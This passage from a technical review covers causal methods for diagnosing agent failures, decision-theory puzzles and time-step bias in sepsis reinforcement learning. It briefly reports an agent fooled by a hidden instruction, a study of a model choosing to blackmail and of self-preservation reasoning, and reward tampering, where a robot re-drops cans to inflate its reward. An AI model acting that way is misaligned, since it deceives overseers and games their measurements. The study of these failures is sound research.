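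Shah's program tests a step by experiment. It can make the agent repeat a decision, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. In the basic test, the program keeps everything before the step unchanged, has the same agent make that decision again, and continues to the end. It does this many times and compares the failure rate with the original outcome.

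Rerunning an agent from an early decision also repeats all the later ones, which can make a harmless step look responsible for a failure. For example, if a three-step run failed because of step 2, where the agent makes the wrong choice 30% of the time, rerunning it from step 1 would usually avoid the failure even if step 1 had nothing to do with it.

| Where the rerun starts | Failure rate |
|---|---|
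| Step 1 | 30% |
| Step 2 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 100% |

Steps 1 and 2 appear equally important, although step 1 has no influence. Shah's rule is to choose the latest step with a statistically clear effect, which is step 2. After step 2, the agent can no longer save the run by deciding again.

Repeating decisions reveals only causes that depend on chance. If the hidden instruction fools the agent every time, all the reruns fail and no step has an effect. The developer then needs a different intervention, such as deleting the instruction from the history.

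Some runs fail only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent repeats it. The run always fails with both original decisions, fails 30% of the time if the agent repeats one step, and fails 9% of the time if it repeats both. Rerunning from the first step repeats both and lowers the failure rate by 91 percentage points, while rerunning from the second repeats only that step and lowers it by 70. These reductions add up to 161 points, more than the original failure rate of 100%.

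Shah therefore also uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It adds the original decisions back in every possible order and averages the increase in failures that each one brings:

½ × (0.30 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.30) = 0.455

Each of the two steps receives 0.455, half of the full 0.91. In a simulated test with the same total, the program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third. These tests have known answers, so they show that the calculation works, but not how accurate it is on real agents, whose runs have many more steps.

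### Repairs and placebos

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a step in a failed run whose correction would have prevented the failure. A language model proposes three small corrections for a step, and the program works out what would have followed each one. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. This method produced repairs for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across mathematics, programming, web search and medical questions.

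Only the programming tasks were fully tested by re-execution, with 201 repairs among 488 failures. For the other 354 repairs, a model predicted the outcome. The definition of responsibility is also broad. If an agent makes an error in step 2 and could still notice it in step 5, a correction at either step may succeed. The method shows where someone could have intervened, which may not be where the problem began.

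A repaired run might also have succeeded by luck, because the agent can behave differently each time. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a control for this. The researchers restore the environment to the moment before a chosen action, replace the action, and let the agent continue. They also run a placebo, in which they keep the original action and let the agent continue again from there. Suppose 60% of runs succeed with the new action and 40% succeed with the placebo. The new action then accounts for only 20 of the 60 percentage points.

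### Deleting one document from a search

*Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studies what a search agent gains from each document it reads. In one example, the agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. From the first useful passage, it learned only that Linda Lingle had been the sixth governor. This did not answer the question, but it gave the agent a name to search for.

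The researchers ran an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 1,000 questions that require several pieces of information. They deleted one document at a time and replayed the rest of each search. A combined score measured whether the deletion worsened the answer or the next search, or added steps. For comparison, they gave each document on its own to a model and checked whether the document improved the answer.

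Across 23,322 deletions, the two measures were almost unrelated (correlation −0.026). About 36% of the documents helped the agent's search in the replay but did not help the separate reader. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call these bridge documents and caution that the percentage is not a separate finding. Only 3.3% of documents helped the separate reader at all, so nearly every document that helped in the replay had to be a bridge document.

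Some of these apparent bridge documents may not have mattered. The typical deletion changed nothing, and on average deletions slightly improved the final answer. The study had no placebo replay like the one in *ReplayRCA*, and its agent was only approximately repeatable, so in some cases a small change in the text, rather than the loss of the document's content, may have sent the agent in a worse direction.

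Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also adjusted for an effect of the treatment when they grouped searches by their length after the deletion. A deletion that lengthens a search both raises the document's score and moves the search into a longer group. The share of bridge documents rose from 22% in searches with two steps to 42% in those with four. The researchers withdrew their claim that harder questions depend more on such documents after finding that the grouping could explain the whole trend.

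Deleting one document at a time can miss causes when either one is enough to produce the same effect. In the Hawaii example, the agent had already read that Lingle was a Republican, so deleting a later passage about her party made no difference. If two passages both supply the party, deleting either one may have no effect, although deleting both would. Similarly, if a safety check and a human reviewer would each have stopped an action, an analyst who removes them one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

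### Changing what an agent has written in its reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer may want to know whether this text influences the action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests this directly in a navigation model by replacing its reasoning with a fixed passage that recommends turning right, while keeping the images and instructions the same. Any systematic change in the decision is then an effect of the text.

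In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first reasoning step of a GPT-4o agent and let the agent continue. The final answer stayed essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of mathematics cases. Khanzadeh concludes that the written reasoning is often only for show. The evidence is thin, because the paper describes 500 questions but its analysis refers to 30 audited reasoning texts.

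The result has another explanation. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. An agent that corrects a false statement in its reasoning may be using the reasoning well. Distinguishing the two explanations would require preventing the later correction or checking whether removing it changes the answer.

*Thought Branches* (2025) provides evidence that experiments that use unnatural edits can underestimate how much a model's reasoning influences its decisions. The researchers studied scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Sentences written by hand, taken from another model or copied from a different context had little effect on these choices, and the model often ignored or quickly contradicted them. The effects were larger and more coherent when the model wrote a new sentence itself at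 the same point. However, sentences about self-preservation had little effect with any of the methods, so unnatural edits are a less likely explanation for that result.

Even a natural edit can leave the same information elsewhere in the text. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), agents based on small Qwen models decided what to do with log files that were either locked or unlocked. The researchers changed one statement about a file's status. In one of the two task versions, this made the corresponding command more likely, but the effect was only 28% as large as that of replacing the entire reasoning in one model and 23% as large in the other. A control edit that changed only capital letters had almost no effect.

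In one example, the edited reasoning listed a file called alpha.log as unlocked but still contained the old conclusion that report.txt was the only unlocked file. The agent acted on report.txt. This suggests that changing the status of alpha.log had little effect on its own because the agent had already written a plan based on its old status. The experiment tests how the agent uses finished reasoning, not how it came to write that reasoning.

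### What a replay has to restore

All these replays require returning the agent to the same situation, and a transcript alone may not be enough to do that. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) mentions hidden conditions such as a tool's internal counters and the version of the search index. If a tool stops working after ten calls and the replay resets its call counter, a change in the outcome may come from the reset. In *ReplayRCA*, the program therefore repeats every recorded action before an experiment and checks that each result matches the original exactly.

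Replaying an agent's run works in a closed test environment with predictable tools, but it is often impossible when the agent has sent an email, made a payment or searched a website that has since changed. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, identify such irreversible actions and missing hidden information as obstacles to causal analysis outside the laboratory. Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools for the same reason. A developer can also replay a real failure with imitation tools, but the result depends on how closely they match the real services.

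Shah notes that hosted language models can also give different outputs for the same input, even on settings meant to remove randomness, partly because the provider processes many requests together. His program therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. Running a model locally with a fixed random seed can avoid much of this variation.

Some of these obstacles are easier to remove before a run than after it. A developer can save the state of the tools, the model's version, the search results and any random seeds as the agent works. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that the records agent providers keep determine which effects anyone can estimate later.

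## Where the mapping fails

Adjusting logged data for confounding and replaying an agent's run both assume that the rest of the environment works the same way no matter what chooses the actions. Bareinboim and colleagues hold that every standard reinforcement learning task implicitly encodes a structural causal model. On this view, if the mapping from reinforcement learning to causal terms gives a wrong answer, the model is missing a variable or an arrow. This is true of some failures, but in others we must decide which question to ask before we can complete the model.

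### A box that pays according to the policy

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case of an environment that responds to a policy and not only to an action. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a version with small payoffs. An agent can take a closed box alone, or the box and a sure prize of 1. Beforehand, a predictor reads the agent's policy and puts 10 in the box with probability p, which is the agent's own probability of taking only the box. The expected rewards are:

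- Taking only the box: 10p
- Taking both: 10p + 1

Taking both is better by 1 at every p. But the average reward of the whole policy is:

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 1) = 1 + 9p

An agent that always takes only the box therefore earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 1.

Suppose two agents with different policies play 1,000 rounds each. The table shows their average rewards.

| | Only the box | Both | All rounds |
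|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with p = 0.9 | 9 (900 rounds) | 10 (100 rounds) | 9.1 |
| Agent with p = 0.1 | 1 (100 rounds) | 2 (900 rounds) | 1.9 |
| Both agents together | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.5 |

This is the same reversal as in the kidney-stone records. Taking both earns more for each agent but less in the combined log, because the policy is a common cause of the action and the reward:

action ← policy → contents of the box → reward

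Adjusting for the policy blocks this path and correctly shows that taking both adds 1. In the kidney stone example, the adjusted figure was the right one to act on, but here acting on it would lead a designer to build an agent that earns 1 instead of 10.

Importance weighting assumes that replacing the rule that chooses the action leaves every other equation unchanged, and here that assumption fails. Applied to the log of the agent with p = 0.9, it gives an estimate of 10 for always taking both, the average of the 100 rounds in which that agent took both. The true figure is 1, because the predictor would leave the box empty for an agent that always takes both.

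*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) repairs the graph by adding the policy as a variable. Intervening on the policy changes both the action and the prediction, whereas intervening on the action does not affect the box. To estimate the effect of the policy, an experimenter assigns policies at random instead of actions and lets the predictor read them. A structural causal model therefore covers this case, with the policy as the treatment instead of the action.

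The graph does not determine which effect should guide an agent that already faces the boxes. Under causal decision theory, the agent should choose the action with the best causal effect, which is to take both boxes, while under functional decision theory it should follow the best decision rule, which is to take only the opaque box. A designer who writes the agent's program before the predictor reads it can avoid this dispute, because the choice of program causally affects what is in the opaque box.

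Taking only the box can be the best policy even when the predictor is often wrong. Aryal and colleagues consider a predictor with accuracy α, which predicts with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α that the agent will take only the box, where p is the agent's probability of doing so. Raising p from 0 to 1 adds 10(2α − 1) to the expected contents of the box but gives up the sure prize of 1, so it increases the expected reward if α is above 0.55. Their agent chose the best policy at every accuracy they tried. This tests planning, because the agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, and any planner that compared whole policies by expected reward would have made the same choices.

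### Careful cars and ratifiable policies

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give a more practical example in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. A self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they behave the same way on both kinds of day, and careful driving does better. Once many careful self-driving cars are on the road, people learn that these cars rarely take risks and start to cut them off. Careful driving then takes longer and loses some of its safety benefit. The experiment had no confounding, but it measured the effect of driving carefully on a given day, not the effect of being known as a careful car.

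Bell and colleagues studied agents that learn action values and choose the action with the highest value. They proved that such an agent can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions all have the highest value when the agent follows it. In the box game, an agent close to p = 1 that sometimes explores will find that taking both pays 1 more. It then takes both more often, so the predictor fills the box less often, but taking both still looks better by 1. The only ratifiable policy is to take both every time.

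The theorem applies to agents whose estimates for all actions become accurate, which normally requires them to keep exploring. An agent that stops exploring early may stay with the closed box by luck. Some agents never settle. In one of Bell and colleagues' examples, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death, who knows the traveller's probabilities, goes to each city with the same probability as the traveller. The traveller earns 10 by avoiding Death and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to choose by tossing a fair coin, which earns 5 on average. An agent that usually takes its favourite action and explores a little can't converge to equal probabilities, so its favourite keeps changing.

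These results qualify Schulte and Poupart's argument about online learning. With a fixed policy, the agent in the box game faces no hidden confounding and correctly estimates that taking both adds 1, but that estimate isn't enough to find the best policy. If the policy changes during training, a replay buffer mixes rounds from different policies, as in the combined row of the table.

Performative reinforcement learning studies the same problem in longer tasks. Each policy produces an environment with its own transition probabilities and rewards. A policy is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces. It is performatively optimal if it earns at least as much in that environment as any other policy would earn in the environment that other policy would produce. In the box game, taking both is performatively stable and earns 1, while taking only the box is performatively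 optimal and earns 10. A company that repeatedly collects data, retrains as if the environment were fixed and deploys the result will move towards the stable policy.

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) instead estimates how the return changes when the environment responds to a slightly different policy. In the box game, p = 0.49 earns 5.41 and p = 0.51 earns 5.59, so the agent should raise p. The paper's guarantee requires the environment to change smoothly with the policy. If the predictor filled the box only for agents with p above 0.99, small changes around 0.5 would favor lowering p, because raising it slightly would give up the sure prize more often while the box stayed empty.

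Some environments base rewards on what the agent would have done under different circumstances. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one that simulates the agent at every step. The agent earns 1 if it would have taken the same action had all its earlier rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. No record of states and actions shows what the agent would have done with other rewards, so a causal model of this environment has to include the agent's program.

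### Other agents that learn

Other agents can also respond to a policy by learning from its results. Suppose two can robots, A and B, work in an office where the kitchen yields four cans an hour and the lobby three. If both search the same place, they share the cans equally. Robot A's hourly reward is then:

| | B in the kitchen | B in the lobby |
|---|---|---|
| A in the kitchen | 2 | 4 |
| A in the lobby | 3 | 1.5 |

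B currently searches the kitchen. An engineer who randomly assigns A to the kitchen or the lobby each hour will find that A collects one more can in the lobby. But if A stays in the kitchen for weeks, B will learn that it can collect three cans in the lobby instead of two in the kitchen, and will move. A will then collect four. If A had moved to the lobby permanently, B would have stayed in the kitchen and A would have collected three. The short experiment correctly measures the effect of where A searches for one hour, but it ranks the two permanent policies incorrectly.

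This case violates the no-interference assumption, which *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) also makes for logged data. If B never changed its behaviour, it would be enough to treat both robots' actions as a joint treatment. Because B learns, the model must also include B's learning rule and when the engineer measures the outcome. The effect of sending A to the kitchen then has at least two correct values, minus one can before B adapts and plus one afterwards.

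The richer model is hard to obtain because it requires knowing how the other agents learn. One substitute, from game theory, is to assume that everyone responds in their own best interest. Bell and colleagues doubt that this describes drivers, who probably don't reason carefully about rare events such as crashes. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) points out that even best responses can change abruptly after a small change in policy. Mandal therefore studies agents that draw a policy at random from a mixture for each episode. A learning algorithm can always find a mixture that no small adjustment appears to improve, however the environment responds. But in some environments, the agent has a clearly better alternative to every mixture, even if the environment didn't respond to the switch.

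Briglia tested agents that ignored each other's influence. Each agent learned its own causal model from its own data and used it to rule out actions with poor predicted rewards. This made learning faster and safer in tasks that required only partial cooperation, but the gains shrank in tasks that required close cooperation. Briglia considers the foundations of causal reasoning less clear for several learners than for one.

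Two agents may also be copies of the same program. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard causal analysis, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) criticises, one player's action changes while the other's probability of cooperating stays fixed, so defecting is the better choice. MacDermott and colleagues note that intervening on a copy's policy could mean changing that copy alone or changing the shared code everywhere it runs. Similarly, a car manufacturer can update one car or the whole fleet. A causal model can describe either experiment, but the manufacturer has to specify which one it means.

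### Rewards that the action can change

A reward is a measurement, and an action can change it without producing what the designer wanted. Suppose a sensor on the can robot's bin adds 1 to the reward whenever a can falls in. The robot normally collects two cans an hour. It then learns to lift one can out and drop it back in 30 times an hour. A randomised experiment would show that this raises the hourly reward by 28. The effect is causal and unconfounded, but the robot now collects no new cans.

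*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses such cases with causal influence diagrams, causal graphs that mark an agent's decisions and goals. The 2021 journal version separates tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Dropping the same can repeatedly is input tampering, while rewriting the program so that each can counts as ten is reward function tampering. The paper describes design principles for each kind that remove the agent's incentive to tamper.

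The mapping assumes that the recorded outcome is the outcome of interest, and here that assumption fails. A richer model can include both outcomes, with one arrow from the action to the cans collected and another from the action to the sensor's count. An engineer who also counts the cans by hand can then estimate both effects. But the model doesn't show that the office wants cans rather than counts, so someone has to decide that before choosing the outcome variable.

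Less obvious versions occur in medicine. The OVISS agent earned points for improvements in blood pressure, which vasopressin raises directly. The agent could therefore earn some reward for giving the drug even if the patient were no more likely to survive. The large penalty for death reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Actions can also change the people whose satisfaction the reward is meant to measure. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) gives the example of a recommendation system that changes users' preferences by repeatedly suggesting certain content. If users click more often after a year, the system may have learned what they like or changed it. Given suitable data, a causal model that includes preferences as a variable can distinguish these explanations. But it can't determine whether to judge the system by users' old preferences or their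 new ones, because that isn't a causal question.

### One action, several treatments

A causal effect also needs a clearly defined treatment. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) follows the AI Clinician in sorting doses into 25 actions by combining five fluid levels with five vasopressor levels. The highest fluid level is 500 millilitres or more per hour, so two litres and four litres over a four-hour step count as the same action. The vasopressor level depends on the highest dose during the step, so a brief peak and four hours at that dose can also count as the same action.

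In an invented example, 100 patients in the same state receive the highest fluid level over four hours, and chance alone determines the exact volume. Of the 80 who get two litres, 72 survive, and of the 20 who get four litres, 10 survive. The action's survival rate is 82%, but it would be 50% if a pump always gave four litres under the same label. This violates consistency, because the logged action doesn't determine how much fluid a patient receives.

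Finer categories repair the mapping, but they worsen overlap because each contains fewer patients. An analyst can also define the action as "whatever volume these doctors give at this level". The 82% is then correct, but only for hospitals where doctors divide the volumes the same way.

In a structural causal model, the do-operator applies to any variable. Schulte and Poupart's examples from their soccer model include injuring the player and ensuring that the attack ends in a goal. Both are mathematically defined, but "injuring the player" doesn't specify the injury, and a bruised foot would probably affect shooting differently from a concussion. MacDermott and colleagues state that a causal model has to specify how to intervene on each variable and how to measure it. Structural causal models can cover ill-defined actions only after someone has supplied these details.

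A clear action can still have an effect that is easy to misread. Suppose the can robot has never been in the basement, and an engineer forces it down the ramp. There are plenty of cans, but the robot wanders about until its battery runs flat, for a reward of −3. A robot with practice in the basement would have collected five cans. The −3 is a correct action value under the robot's current policy, so it reflects how this robot would behave in the basement rather than whether the basement is a good place to look for cans. Letting the robot practise there would show whether it is.

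An offline learner can't try actions and observe the results. Sun and Tang use an algorithm that rules out any action whose estimated probability under the doctors' policy is below a threshold. This avoids guesses about rare treatments, but it doesn't add the data needed for overlap.

### Time steps that put the effect into the state

Hospitals record measurements and treatments at irregular times, while most reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for regular time steps. Four-hour steps, like the AI Clinician's, are the most common choice. Of the 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, ten used only this length.

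If the state is an average over the same four hours as the treatment, it can include the treatment's effect. Suppose a severely ill patient has a blood pressure of 55 at 8 a.m. and gets a drug at 9 a.m. that raises it to 75. The average from 8 a.m. to noon might be 65. A moderately ill patient has a steady pressure of 65 and gets no drug. Both are in the state "65". With invented survival rates, the comparison is:

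| Patients in state "65" | Blood pressure at 8 a.m. | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 55 | 70% |
| Untreated | 65 | 90% |

If severely ill patients have a 50% survival rate without the drug, the drug raises their survival by 20 percentage points, yet it appears to lower survival by 20 points. Assigning the drug at random would not remove this bias, which comes from adjusting for a state that is partly an effect of the action. Among patients with an average of 65, those treated would still be severely ill and those untreated moderately ill.

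Sun and Tang avoid this error by taking the state from one window and the action from the next. The action's effect then cannot enter the state, but the state may be out of date. If a doctor gives a drug at 3 p.m. because of a reading at 2.30 p.m., a state based on the morning does not contain that reading. The reading is a hidden confounder, even though it was in the hospital's original records.

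*Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making* (Schulam and Saria, 2018) demonstrates this second problem in a simulation of a system that moves like a spring. Actions depended on recent measurements to varying degrees, and Schulam and Saria averaged the measurements over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps. When actions did not depend on the measurements, every model estimated their effect correctly. As the dependence grew stronger, the models with long windows became biased, and those with windows of 20 and 25 steps estimated an effect in the wrong direction. A model that used the exact times stayed accurate. All the models had the correct values for everything except the action's effect, so differences between them must come from the windows.

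A richer causal model fully repairs this failure if the original times are still available, because the question has not changed. Schulam and Saria recommend continuous-time models. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) adapts standard algorithms to steps of varying length and applies them to dosing warfarin, a blood thinner.

Shorter steps are a simpler remedy, but they make importance weighting noisier because an 80-hour record contains 80 decisions with one-hour steps and only 20 with four-hour steps. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients. Policies with one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall, provided that the learning algorithm used a fixed estimate of the doctors' policy. These results come from recorded data, so they can't show that patients would do better.

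Evaluation on recorded data can miss the harm done by treating decisions as evenly spaced in time. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) used a simulated trial to test policies that had learned from records with artificially regular time steps. These policies adapted poorly when the time between decisions varied, as it does in a hospital. Standard evaluation on past records did not reveal this weakness when those records used the same regular steps.
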